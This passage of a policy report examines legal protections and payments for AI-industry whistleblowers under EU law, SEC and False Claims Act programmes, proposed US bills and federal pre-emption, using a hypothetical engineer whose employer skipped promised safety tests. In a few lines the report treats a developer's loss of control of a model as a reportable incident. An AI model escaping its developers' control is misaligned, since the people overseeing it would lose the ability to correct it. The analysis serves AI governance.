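California's law expressly protects none of these disclosures. It is less clear what happens if she reports only to the AI Office and hears nothing. The directive's time limits apply to national authorities, and the AI Office has voluntarily adopted similar ones. Since people who report to EU bodies qualify for protection "under the same conditions" as those who report to national authorities, she could argue that she may go public with protection once the same limits pass. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened,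 expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which can refer the case to Brussels.

The directive requires full compensation for the damage that retaliation causes but offers no awards like those the SEC pays, so a successful case can at best restore what the whistleblower lost.

How well this works depends on national law. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted legislation by July 2025. They also note that in 2024 the Commission found that several still needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation, and they warn that some countries may be slow to add the AI Act.

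### Before August 2026, and after the omnibus

Anyone who used the tool in its first eight months had weaker protection. The Commission warned at the launch that "currently, there is no legal protection against retaliation" for such reports, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. People had to rely on anonymity and the AI Office's promise of confidentiality.

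Some of them may have had protection under other laws. The directive already covered breaches of EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security, so an employee who reported that a chatbot leaked customers' personal data could claim its protection. AIWI argues that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, which would have brought all reports of its breaches under the directive from the start. This is doubtful because the directive covers only breaches of the product safety laws listed in its annex. The Commission's warning is also evidence against AIWI's reading.

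In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the whistleblower protections were due to start. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a delay of 12 or 16 months to the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. It mentions no delay to whistleblower protection, so the start date of 2 August appears not to have changed.

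The omnibus still narrows what people can usefully report for now, because a provider can't infringe a high-risk duty that doesn't yet apply. An employee who reports such a failure early would need to find another law that it breaks. The delay affects high-risk systems and doesn't change the duties of frontier model providers.

### Reporting to Brussels from the United States

Most of the largest Western developers have their headquarters in the United States, and nothing prevents their American staff from using the tool. Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders might take concerns to Europe if they find no expert authority at home. AIWI notes that the SEC also accepts tips from abroad, and that people outside the United States received 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021.

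AIWI says a California-based employee gets no protection from retaliation under EU law, because the directive covers people whose contracts EU law governs. Koivula and Koch agree that the working relationship must fall under EU law and that citizenship is irrelevant. But they would include someone who works in the EU on a foreign contract, whom AIWI's wording seems to leave out. A researcher working in Paris on a Californian contract would want to know whether the directive protects them before reporting.

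A lawyer could argue that the directive protects anyone who reports a breach of EU law, because its list of protected people begins with "at least" and it has no explicit rule that they must work in Europe. The argument is weak, because the directive tells member states to provide remedies in their own legal systems, and a Californian court would have little reason to apply them to a Californian employment contract. The argument might be stronger if a European subsidiary was the employer or carried out the retaliation.

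American law may fill part of the gap. AIWI says an employee might gain protection through the SEC's programme if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. She would have to follow a separate SEC procedure. SB 53's protection for reports of a catastrophic risk doesn't cover reports to foreign authorities. A court would have to decide whether the AI Office counts as a government agency under California's general whistleblower statute.

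The US federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets confidentially to officials doesn't mention foreign governments. An American employee who sends technical documents to the European AI Office could therefore face a lawsuit that she would have avoided by sending them to California officials. She could reduce the risk by describing the problem without the documents, or by reporting to the California attorney general as well. For most American staff, anonymity is the main protection the European tool offers.

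### The test case in the European Union

Suppose the engineer in the test case works for the developer in Dublin under an Irish contract. The AI Act may not yet apply to a model that her employer has used only internally. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service.

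A model that no customer has used is outside the Act on a narrow reading, but on a broader one, the exclusion stops applying once staff use the model for ordinary work, such as writing code for the company's products. Recital 97 of the Act gives the broader reading some support, because it exempts a company's own model only when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and anyone relying on the broader reading has to explain how an unreleased model reached the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reports risks from internal deployment alone.

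The engineer may have protection even if the AI Office has no power to act. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the directive covers her information, and she may well have them, since some lawyers believe it does. Her position is stronger if the company plans to release the model in the EU without doing the evaluations, because the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

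The Code of Practice helps her show what the company should have done. Signatories commit to writing and following a safety framework, and to assessing risks during development as well as at release. If her employer has signed, she can point to a commitment that the AI Office already uses to judge compliance. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that a company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against workers who inform authorities about systemic risks. The item on retaliation covers reports of risks even when no law has been broken, but she couldn't sue if her employer ignored it. A voluntary code also can't extend the AI Act to a model that the Act excludes.

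Even if the AI Office decided that the Act applied, some of its strongest measures, such as withdrawing a model from sale or keeping it off the market, wouldn't stop the company's own staff from using the model. A request for information would be more useful, because the company would have to produce the missing evaluations or admit that they don't exist.

If she were a contractor, the directive would protect her on the same terms, and her employer's refusal to renew her contract could count as retaliation. An outside evaluator who noticed the missing test results could also report them, since the directive covers breaches at organisations that people deal with through their work. The directive would also protect the evaluator's organisation, so the developer might have to justify cutting off its access to future models. If the evaluator worked in California under a Californian contract,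 she would have the same problem as the developer's American staff.

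## The SEC's awards for tips and whether they would work for AI

The laws described so far can at best restore what a whistleblower lost, but the SEC can leave her better off. Since 2011 it has paid people whose information led to a successful case. By late 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

### From an anonymous tip to an award

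According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections*, anyone can send the SEC a tip, but someone who wants to stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award needs a lawyer. The lawyer certifies the tip and files it online or on paper. Securities Lawyer 101's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the tipster must give the lawyer a copy of the form, signed under penalty of perjury. The SEC learns the tipster's name only if it is about to pay an award. Even an insider who doesn't want money has reason to ask to join the programme, because the law gives its members extra confidentiality.

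She must also send the information to the SEC herself. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* warns that telling another agency or the news media is not enough. Corso (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible bribery scheme but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

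At least two SEC lawyers evaluate each tip, according to National Law Review's *What happens after I submit a tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office?* (2018). They assign specific, credible and timely tips to a regional office or a specialist unit for investigation. The SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A tip is more likely to be investigated if it identifies a misleading statement and the document that contradicts it.

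The SEC pays for tips only after it wins or settles a case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, which can include fines, repaid profits and interest. It then posts a notice, and tipsters have 90 days to claim an award. Successful claimants share between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. In one case described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower had identified key witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything. Awards come from a special fund, so they don't reduce what harmed investors get back.

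The SEC normally pays the full 30% if the largest possible award is $5 million or less, unless the whistleblower gave little help, took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system. For larger awards, staff weigh how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. In fiscal 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

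### How often the SEC pays

National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* compares the past four fiscal years. The number of stand-alone cases is the best measure of new enforcement because it excludes follow-on proceedings and late filings.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Total awarded | Stand-alone cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 501 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 431 |
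| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 303 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 235 |

The SEC's 2026 awards went to 65 people, up from 48 in 2025, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That is one recipient for every 400 tips received in 2026. The ratio is only a rough guide to a tipster's chances, because cases take years and most of the people paid in 2026 sent their tips much earlier. A few people can also skew the ratio by sending many tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, and without theirs the ratio for that year is about one in 310.

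Most people who claim an award don't get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people, nearly six for each person it paid. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, or about $1.7 million excluding one person who received more than $50 million in April. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that the company in that case had misled investors about the success of one of its units.

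### Private lawsuits on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act gives a whistleblower more control over her case than the SEC's program does, because an SEC tipster can't continue a case that the agency drops. The Act lets a private person sue anyone who has cheated the federal government out of money. She files the lawsuit under seal, so the defendant doesn't learn of it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. She normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it declines and she wins alone.

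The False Claims Act has no $1 million threshold, and the defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. But the whistleblower's name usually becomes public when the court unseals the case.

An AI developer could face such a lawsuit if it sold a model to a federal agency under a contract that required safety tests, skipped the tests and billed the agency anyway. The act wouldn't cover a dangerous model that the company used only internally and never billed the government for.

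### Evidence on paying whistleblowers

Much of the research concerns the False Claims Act. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can therefore sue under the Act for a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their employer had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

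Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the gap may not be due to money alone. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of money more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used appeals court rulings that changed what whistleblowers under the False Claims Act could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer Justice Department investigations. The department also joined a larger share of the cases, and more of them settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, the share that settled should have fallen.

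Jetson Leder-Luis studied deterrence in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* He compared spending on the types of care that whistleblowers had sued over with spending on other types of care. He estimates that lawsuits that settled for about $1.9 billion saved nearly $19 billion over the following five years. The estimate depends on how well spending on the other types of care shows what would have happened without the lawsuits.

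In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the SEC's programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. They compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies already exposed to it through state laws.

In 2014 two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. Later studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee weaken that conclusion, but another finding may matter more for AI. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 people how they would respond to invented cases of misconduct. Money made less difference when people found the misconduct morally outrageous, and a small reward could be worse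 than none. Many AI insiders who might report a danger care strongly about safety, so a small payment could put them off. But answers to invented cases may not predict what people do when their own jobs are at risk.

None of these studies measures reports of a danger that has not yet caused harm. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos come closer in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), which uses complaints about workplace safety. Employees complained more after their state raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Reducing what whistleblowers stand to lose can therefore produce more reports even when there is no award.

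### When a safety failure becomes a securities matter

The SEC can pay for a tip about AI safety only if the safety failure is also a securities violation, which usually means the company misled investors about something material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. A developer that skips safety evaluations therefore doesn't break that rule if it never told investors about them, but it may if it told investors that it evaluates every model before using it.

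The SEC has brought cases about similar statements in other industries. In fiscal 2026 it settled with the former chief executive and finance chief of a drug company over misleading statements about a regulator's feedback on their main drug, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). An AI company could make the same kind of misleading statement by misdescribing the results of a safety test, if those results affected when it could release a model or whether customers would buy it.

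If AI developers listed on the stock market, securities law would cover more of their safety failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to list. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks in a registration statement, and it can be liable for omitting required material facts. After listing, it must report regularly to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, even if they never contact the SEC. Listing would therefore partly close the gap in protection that the Supreme Court left for people who report only internally.

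The SEC says it is concentrating on disclosures about AI, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*. But Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that less than 7% of the SEC's stand-alone cases in fiscal 2026, or at most 16, were against public companies and their subsidiaries. The SEC's early AI cases were small. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI, which was too little for anyone to receive an award.

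### The test case at the SEC

Suppose the engineer's employer told investors during a funding round that it follows its published safety framework. Her lawyer could send the SEC an anonymous tip with the passage from the framework, the date staff began using the model and the names of the missing evaluations. She may never have seen the documents the company gave investors, but the SEC can demand them.

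The company would probably argue that three months of missing tests on an unreleased model would not have changed any investor's decision. The SEC would have a stronger case if executives knew the tests were missing when they gave the assurance, or if the company needed the evaluations to release a product that investors were counting on.

Even if the SEC won, she might receive nothing. No investor has lost money yet, so the SEC might find no illegal profits to recover and only impose a fine. It obtained $343 million in fines in fiscal 2026, according to its results as published by Newsfile (2026), an average of about $1.5 million across 235 stand-alone cases. A few large fines may account for much of that total. If the fine in her case were $900,000, she would get no award, even though the SEC would have publicly confirmed that she was right.

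A contractor or someone who works for an outside evaluator could also claim an award, but their organisation could not, because the programme is open only to individuals. An employee whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally has to tell senior people at the company first and wait 120 days, unless they reasonably believe that the SEC must act sooner to prevent substantial harm to investors. An AI developer might argue that this rule also applies to an employee whose main job is checking that staff follow its safety framework.

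### An insider's expected gain and loss

Suppose an insider has $2 million in equity, about as much as Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her employer will identify her, close to the 48% calculated earlier for one of twelve insiders who had already complained to a manager. If identified, she would lose all her equity, so her expected loss is $1 million.

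Suppose also that her tip has a 5% chance of leading to a successful case and an award. This is far above the ratio of recipients to tips at the SEC, but an insider with a lawyer and good evidence should do much better than the average tipster. The award would have to be $20 million to cover her expected loss, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. The company would have to pay about $67 million if she received the maximum share of 30%, or $200 million if she received the minimum of 10%.

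The table applies these assumptions to several penalties. The second row uses the average SEC award, and the others assume a share of 30%.

| Penalty | Award | Expected award | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation, $1 million | $300,000 | $15,000 | –$985,000 |
| Average SEC award in 2026 | $2.4 million | $120,000 | –$880,000 |
| 1% of a $20 billion turnover | $60 million | $3 million | +$2 million |
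| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $180 million | $9 million | +$8 million |

California doesn't pay awards for reports under SB 53, and copying the SEC's rules would not produce an award for a single violation. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the maximum SB 53 penalty is exactly $1 million. Without that threshold, the SEC's maximum award of 30% would come to $300,000, which would not cover the whistleblower's expected loss even if she were certain to win. Several violations in one lawsuit could exceed the threshold, but the award for four maximum penalties would be at most $1.2 million.

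A penalty based on turnover changes the result because it grows with the company. The last row applies the EU AI Act's limit, though the EU pays whistleblowers no share of its fines. If a regulator usually fined companies a hundredth of that limit, the insider would again face an expected loss.

The result depends heavily on the chance that she is identified. If 600 people knew the fact and that chance fell to 10%, her expected loss would be $200,000 and an award of $4 million would cover it. The calculation leaves out the lawyer's share, the years of waiting and any fall in the value of her equity if an investigation hurts the company, but a court might also compensate her for retaliation. Someone who fears a disaster may report even at a loss, and an award would then reduce that loss.

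### Weak tips, bypassed managers and waiting for harm

A large award can attract people with little evidence. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers for whistleblowers, AI is now causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually produce "compelling" cases. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. Lawyers also screen out weak cases, because they usually earn a share of the award and get nothing if the case fails. The SEC still needs many staff to read all the tips. The European AI Office has designated three people to receive reports, and if awards brought in too many tips, they could miss the few that matter.

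Companies also worry that awards will lead employees to bypass their managers. The SEC's 2021 figure suggests that most don't, since three-quarters of award recipients had tried internal routes first. The 2025 report doesn't update that figure. The SEC also encourages internal reporting by sometimes raising the award of someone who used her company's channel. If she goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her information as having arrived on the day she told the company, so she can give her employer a chance to respond without losing her place to a colleague who contacts the SEC before she does. These incentives may matter little to someone who mainly wants to stay anonymous.

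Delayed reporting is a more serious problem for AI than for securities fraud. Penalties tend to grow with the harm, so an award based on the penalty gives an insider a financial reason to wait. In the test case, a report today might lead to a small fine, while a report after a major accident could be worth millions to the insider. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay. If a report of securities fraud still comes late, the SEC can often return some of the money to investors, but it would have no similar remedy for deaths in an AI accident.

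Competition between insiders discourages them from waiting to report. Suppose each of the engineer's eleven colleagues has a 10% chance of reporting the problem in the next month. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31%, so if she waits a month, there is about a 69% chance that someone else will report first. Competition has little effect when only two people know the secret, and outsiders are least likely to discover such secrets.

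The SEC's model has no answer to a danger that breaks no law. Without a violation, there is no penalty to share.

### Fixed bounties and other designs

Congress has already adapted the SEC's model to physical safety. A 2015 law lets the US road safety regulator pay car industry insiders 10% to 30% of sanctions above $1 million. In 2021 it paid its first award, more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported in 2016 that the company was not properly recalling cars with faulty engines. Hyundai had fired him. His case shows that a safety report can earn a large award, though he waited five years for it. The award also depended on detailed recall laws that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia could be fined for breaking.

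With a fixed bounty, the authority would pay for verified information whether or not it later collected a penalty. Some governments already pay rewards that do not depend on a penalty. Britain's competition authority offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, and the US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about certain hacking by foreign governments.

For AI, lawmakers could list the facts they want to know about, such as a promised evaluation that a developer skipped, or a theft of model weights or loss of control that it concealed. The authority would pay a bounty once it had confirmed the fact. If the insider in the earlier calculation had a 50% chance that officials would confirm her report, a bounty of $2 million would cover her expected loss of $1 million. With a 5% chance of payment, she would need $20 million. Twenty bounties of $2 million a year would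 cost $40 million, which lawmakers could raise through a levy on large developers.

A fixed bounty also removes the reward for letting harm grow. The authority could go further and reduce the bounty for each month the insider knew about the problem without reporting it. The authority would have to exclude people who caused the problem they reported, or an employee could skip a test and then claim the bounty for reporting that it was skipped.

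The harder problem is deciding what to pay for when experts disagree about the danger. Officials can check whether a developer ran an evaluation, but they may not be able to tell whether a model would have helped someone build a weapon. A bounty limited to checkable facts would leave out some serious dangers, but an open-ended bounty for "unsafe" conduct would produce many disputes over payment. A bounty would also buy only information, so paying $2 million to learn that a developer had skipped evaluations would achieve little if the authority had no power to make the developer run them.

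An authority could instead promise to replace any equity that a whistleblower lost through retaliation. Unlike a bounty, this would not require officials to estimate how likely her employer was to identify her, because they would pay only if she lost equity. It would also attract fewer people looking for a profit. But she would have to show that retaliation caused the loss, which the parties often dispute in court.

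### Paying for tips on chip smuggling

Awards based on penalties suit export controls better. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a smuggled shipment breaks a specific rule. Investigators can count the chips and trace the invoices. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that illegally exported $50 million worth of chips could owe $100 million. An award of 10% to 30% of that penalty would pay the tipster $10 million to $30 million. Many of the people who might notice smuggling, such as freight agents and data-centre technicians, also have no equity in AI companies to lose.

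The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create such a programme at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines and protect them from retaliation. In late 2026 lawmakers were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four bills as sources of possible wording, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not among them. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

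The programme would still depend on officials who were willing to bring cases. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that the investigation continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade restriction list in November 2026, after newspaper reports had drawn wide attention to the company. Such a restriction stops shipments but collects no fine, so a tipster paid a share of penalties would have earned nothing from it.

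## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would bar employers from punishing AI whistleblowers but would not pay whistleblowers awards. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. The House version is H.R. 3460. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

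### What people could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An employee could therefore report that hundreds of colleagues are able to copy a new model's weights, even if nobody has stolen them. A report about an outdated model might not qualify, because the technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time.

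An AI violation is either of two things:

- a violation of federal law that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that someone commits in the course of it
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to frontier developers, start-ups, and hospitals that use AI to read scans.

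A whistleblower could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also tell her supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. She would need only a reasonable belief that she is reporting a vulnerability or violation. The bill wouldn't protect reports to the press, and it doesn't specify whether "agency" includes state agencies.

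### A serious danger that breaks no law

LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model despite signs that it could help someone make a bioweapon. The bill would protect a tester who told a federal agency. SB 53 would protect her only if she were a covered employee and expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the federal bill has neither condition. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe when interpreting "substantial and specific danger", a phrase from the law on federal employees.

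The words "failure to appropriately respond" make this protection less certain. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the think tank CARMA, object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition. They argue that the tester would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that her employer could point to any safeguard, however weak, as an appropriate response. Their argument somewhat overstates the problem, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But she would still need some basis for that belief, and companies don't always tell testers how they have responded to the findings.

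The condition may also exclude the earliest warnings. If she tells her manager about the danger the day she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to respond. Her employer could argue that the bill doesn't protect this first report, even though a report this early leaves the most time to prevent harm. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the condition, which would solve both problems.

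### The test case under the bill

The bill would give the engineer in the test case less protection than the tester. Her employer skipped evaluations that it had promised in its safety framework, but no federal law requires it to keep that promise. California law does, but the bill doesn't cover violations of state law. To be protected, she would have to reasonably believe either that the company had also broken a federal law, for instance by misleading investors, or that it was ignoring a specific danger. She could point to a danger more easily if an earlier version of the model had come close to a danger threshold.

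Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and add state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. The engineer could then rely on the broken framework alone.

The bill would protect independent contractors, whom California's law probably does not cover. It forbids discrimination in the terms of a contractor's work, and a contractor could argue that this includes refusing to renew a contract. If a staffing agency paid the contractor, however, the developer might not count as the employer.

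The bill would bar an outside evaluator from dismissing an employee for telling an official about a developer. But it would not stop the developer, which doesn't employ her, from ending the evaluator's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation that has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lawson v. FMR*, which extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. The decision is only a partial precedent, because those employees were suing their own employer, whereas the evaluator needs protection from another company.

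### Complaints, remedies and contracts

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the same procedure as in the federal law for aviation workers. The burden of proof would shift from her to the employer in the same way as under SB 53. If the secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had delayed the decision in bad faith.

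The deadlines are confusing. The aviation law gives workers 90 days to complain to the secretary, and the bill sets no other limit for that step. The bill bars lawsuits brought more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after the whistleblower learned the key facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever date is later, but the wording seems to bar a lawsuit once either period has passed. Someone who knew at once why her employer had dismissed her would then have three years instead of six. The bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would have no effect under the stricter reading, so a court might prefer the later date. The 90-day deadline still matters most, because a whistleblower can't sue without first complaining to the secretary.

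A whistleblower who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues report that courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as lost pay. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, double pay would come to about $1.1 million if equity counts, but only $479,000 to $624,000 if it doesn't, which is roughly what she would have earned anyway.

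The bill would stop any contract or company policy from waiving these rights, including an agreement to go to arbitration first. A release like the one OpenAI used could not prevent a former employee from suing over retaliation. But the bill doesn't forbid companies to use such clauses, so a release might still keep her quiet if she believed it was binding. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC can fine a company for a contract's wording alone.

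The bill also has no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, and prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $200 million, compared with $10,000 in California. They also propose that officials and courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. They would protect foreign staff whose employers withdraw their visa sponsorship, who could lose the right to stay in the country as well as their jobs.

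Another of their proposals would let a whistleblower keep her job while the case continues. The aviation procedure already provides part of this, because the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate someone before the final decision. Courts have disagreed, however, about whether they can enforce such orders.

Their most far-reaching proposal is to protect public disclosure in much the same situations as the EU's directive does, unless the information is classified.

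### Trade secrets, security and the burden on employers

The Californian business groups complained that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective. Their complaint applies more strongly to the federal bill, which uses nearly the same words but doesn't limit them to catastrophes or to safety staff.

Companies also have some reason to worry that reports could expose their secrets. The bill protects reports to any member of Congress but sets no rules for keeping them confidential or storing them safely. A detailed account of a security lapse could show a thief how to steal a model. These risks do more to justify a secure reporting channel than to justify leaving insiders unprotected. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who steals documents could not rely on it.

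The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers confidential reports of a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. A whistleblower who reports such a danger might be protected from dismissal but still face a lawsuit over the secrets she revealed.

The bill requires no audits, reports or new staff, so an employer's costs would come mostly from disputes. A company that dismissed a poor performer soon after she raised a concern would have to meet a demanding standard of proof. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues want would make such cases more common. Because the bill defines AI and employers so broadly, many of these disputes could involve businesses with no connection to frontier models.

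### Progress in Congress

The bill has support from both parties. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in 2025 to support the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

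Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting, sometimes privately and in advance. Legal 500 names no objector and described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. Before the current Congress ends, negotiators could still add the protections to the defence bill.

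Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Grassley and Cassidy will therefore lose their committee chairmanships in January, and the bill may depend more on its Democratic sponsors.

### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Another bill could change what state whistleblower laws protect. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower ban in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July 2026 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which deals with catastrophic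 risks. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. Because the ban covers enforcement, it would apply to existing laws too, despite the word "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the section targets.

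Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law and pre-empts SB 53's duty to report incidents. If an employee then tells California's attorney general that her company hid an incident, she would normally no longer be reporting a violation under California's general whistleblower statute, because the duty would have no legal force. She might still be protected if she reasonably believed the duty applied, but that would become harder to argue once the pre-emption was well known.

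The effect on the test case is less clear. Section 9 covers disclosing safety practices, and the engineer wants to report that her employer failed to follow them. She could argue that SB 53's duty to comply with a framework survives even if the duty to publish one does not. Her employer would reply that the two duties belong together and that Congress meant to displace both.

She may not need to win that argument, because the FRONTIER Act has its own duty to publish and follow a framework, and California's general statute also protects reports of federal violations. In some respects the federal duties are stricter:

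- They apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, which could include companies below SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.
- The list of critical safety incidents includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.
- The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. If each day of the engineer's three months counted, the maximum would be about $90 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.
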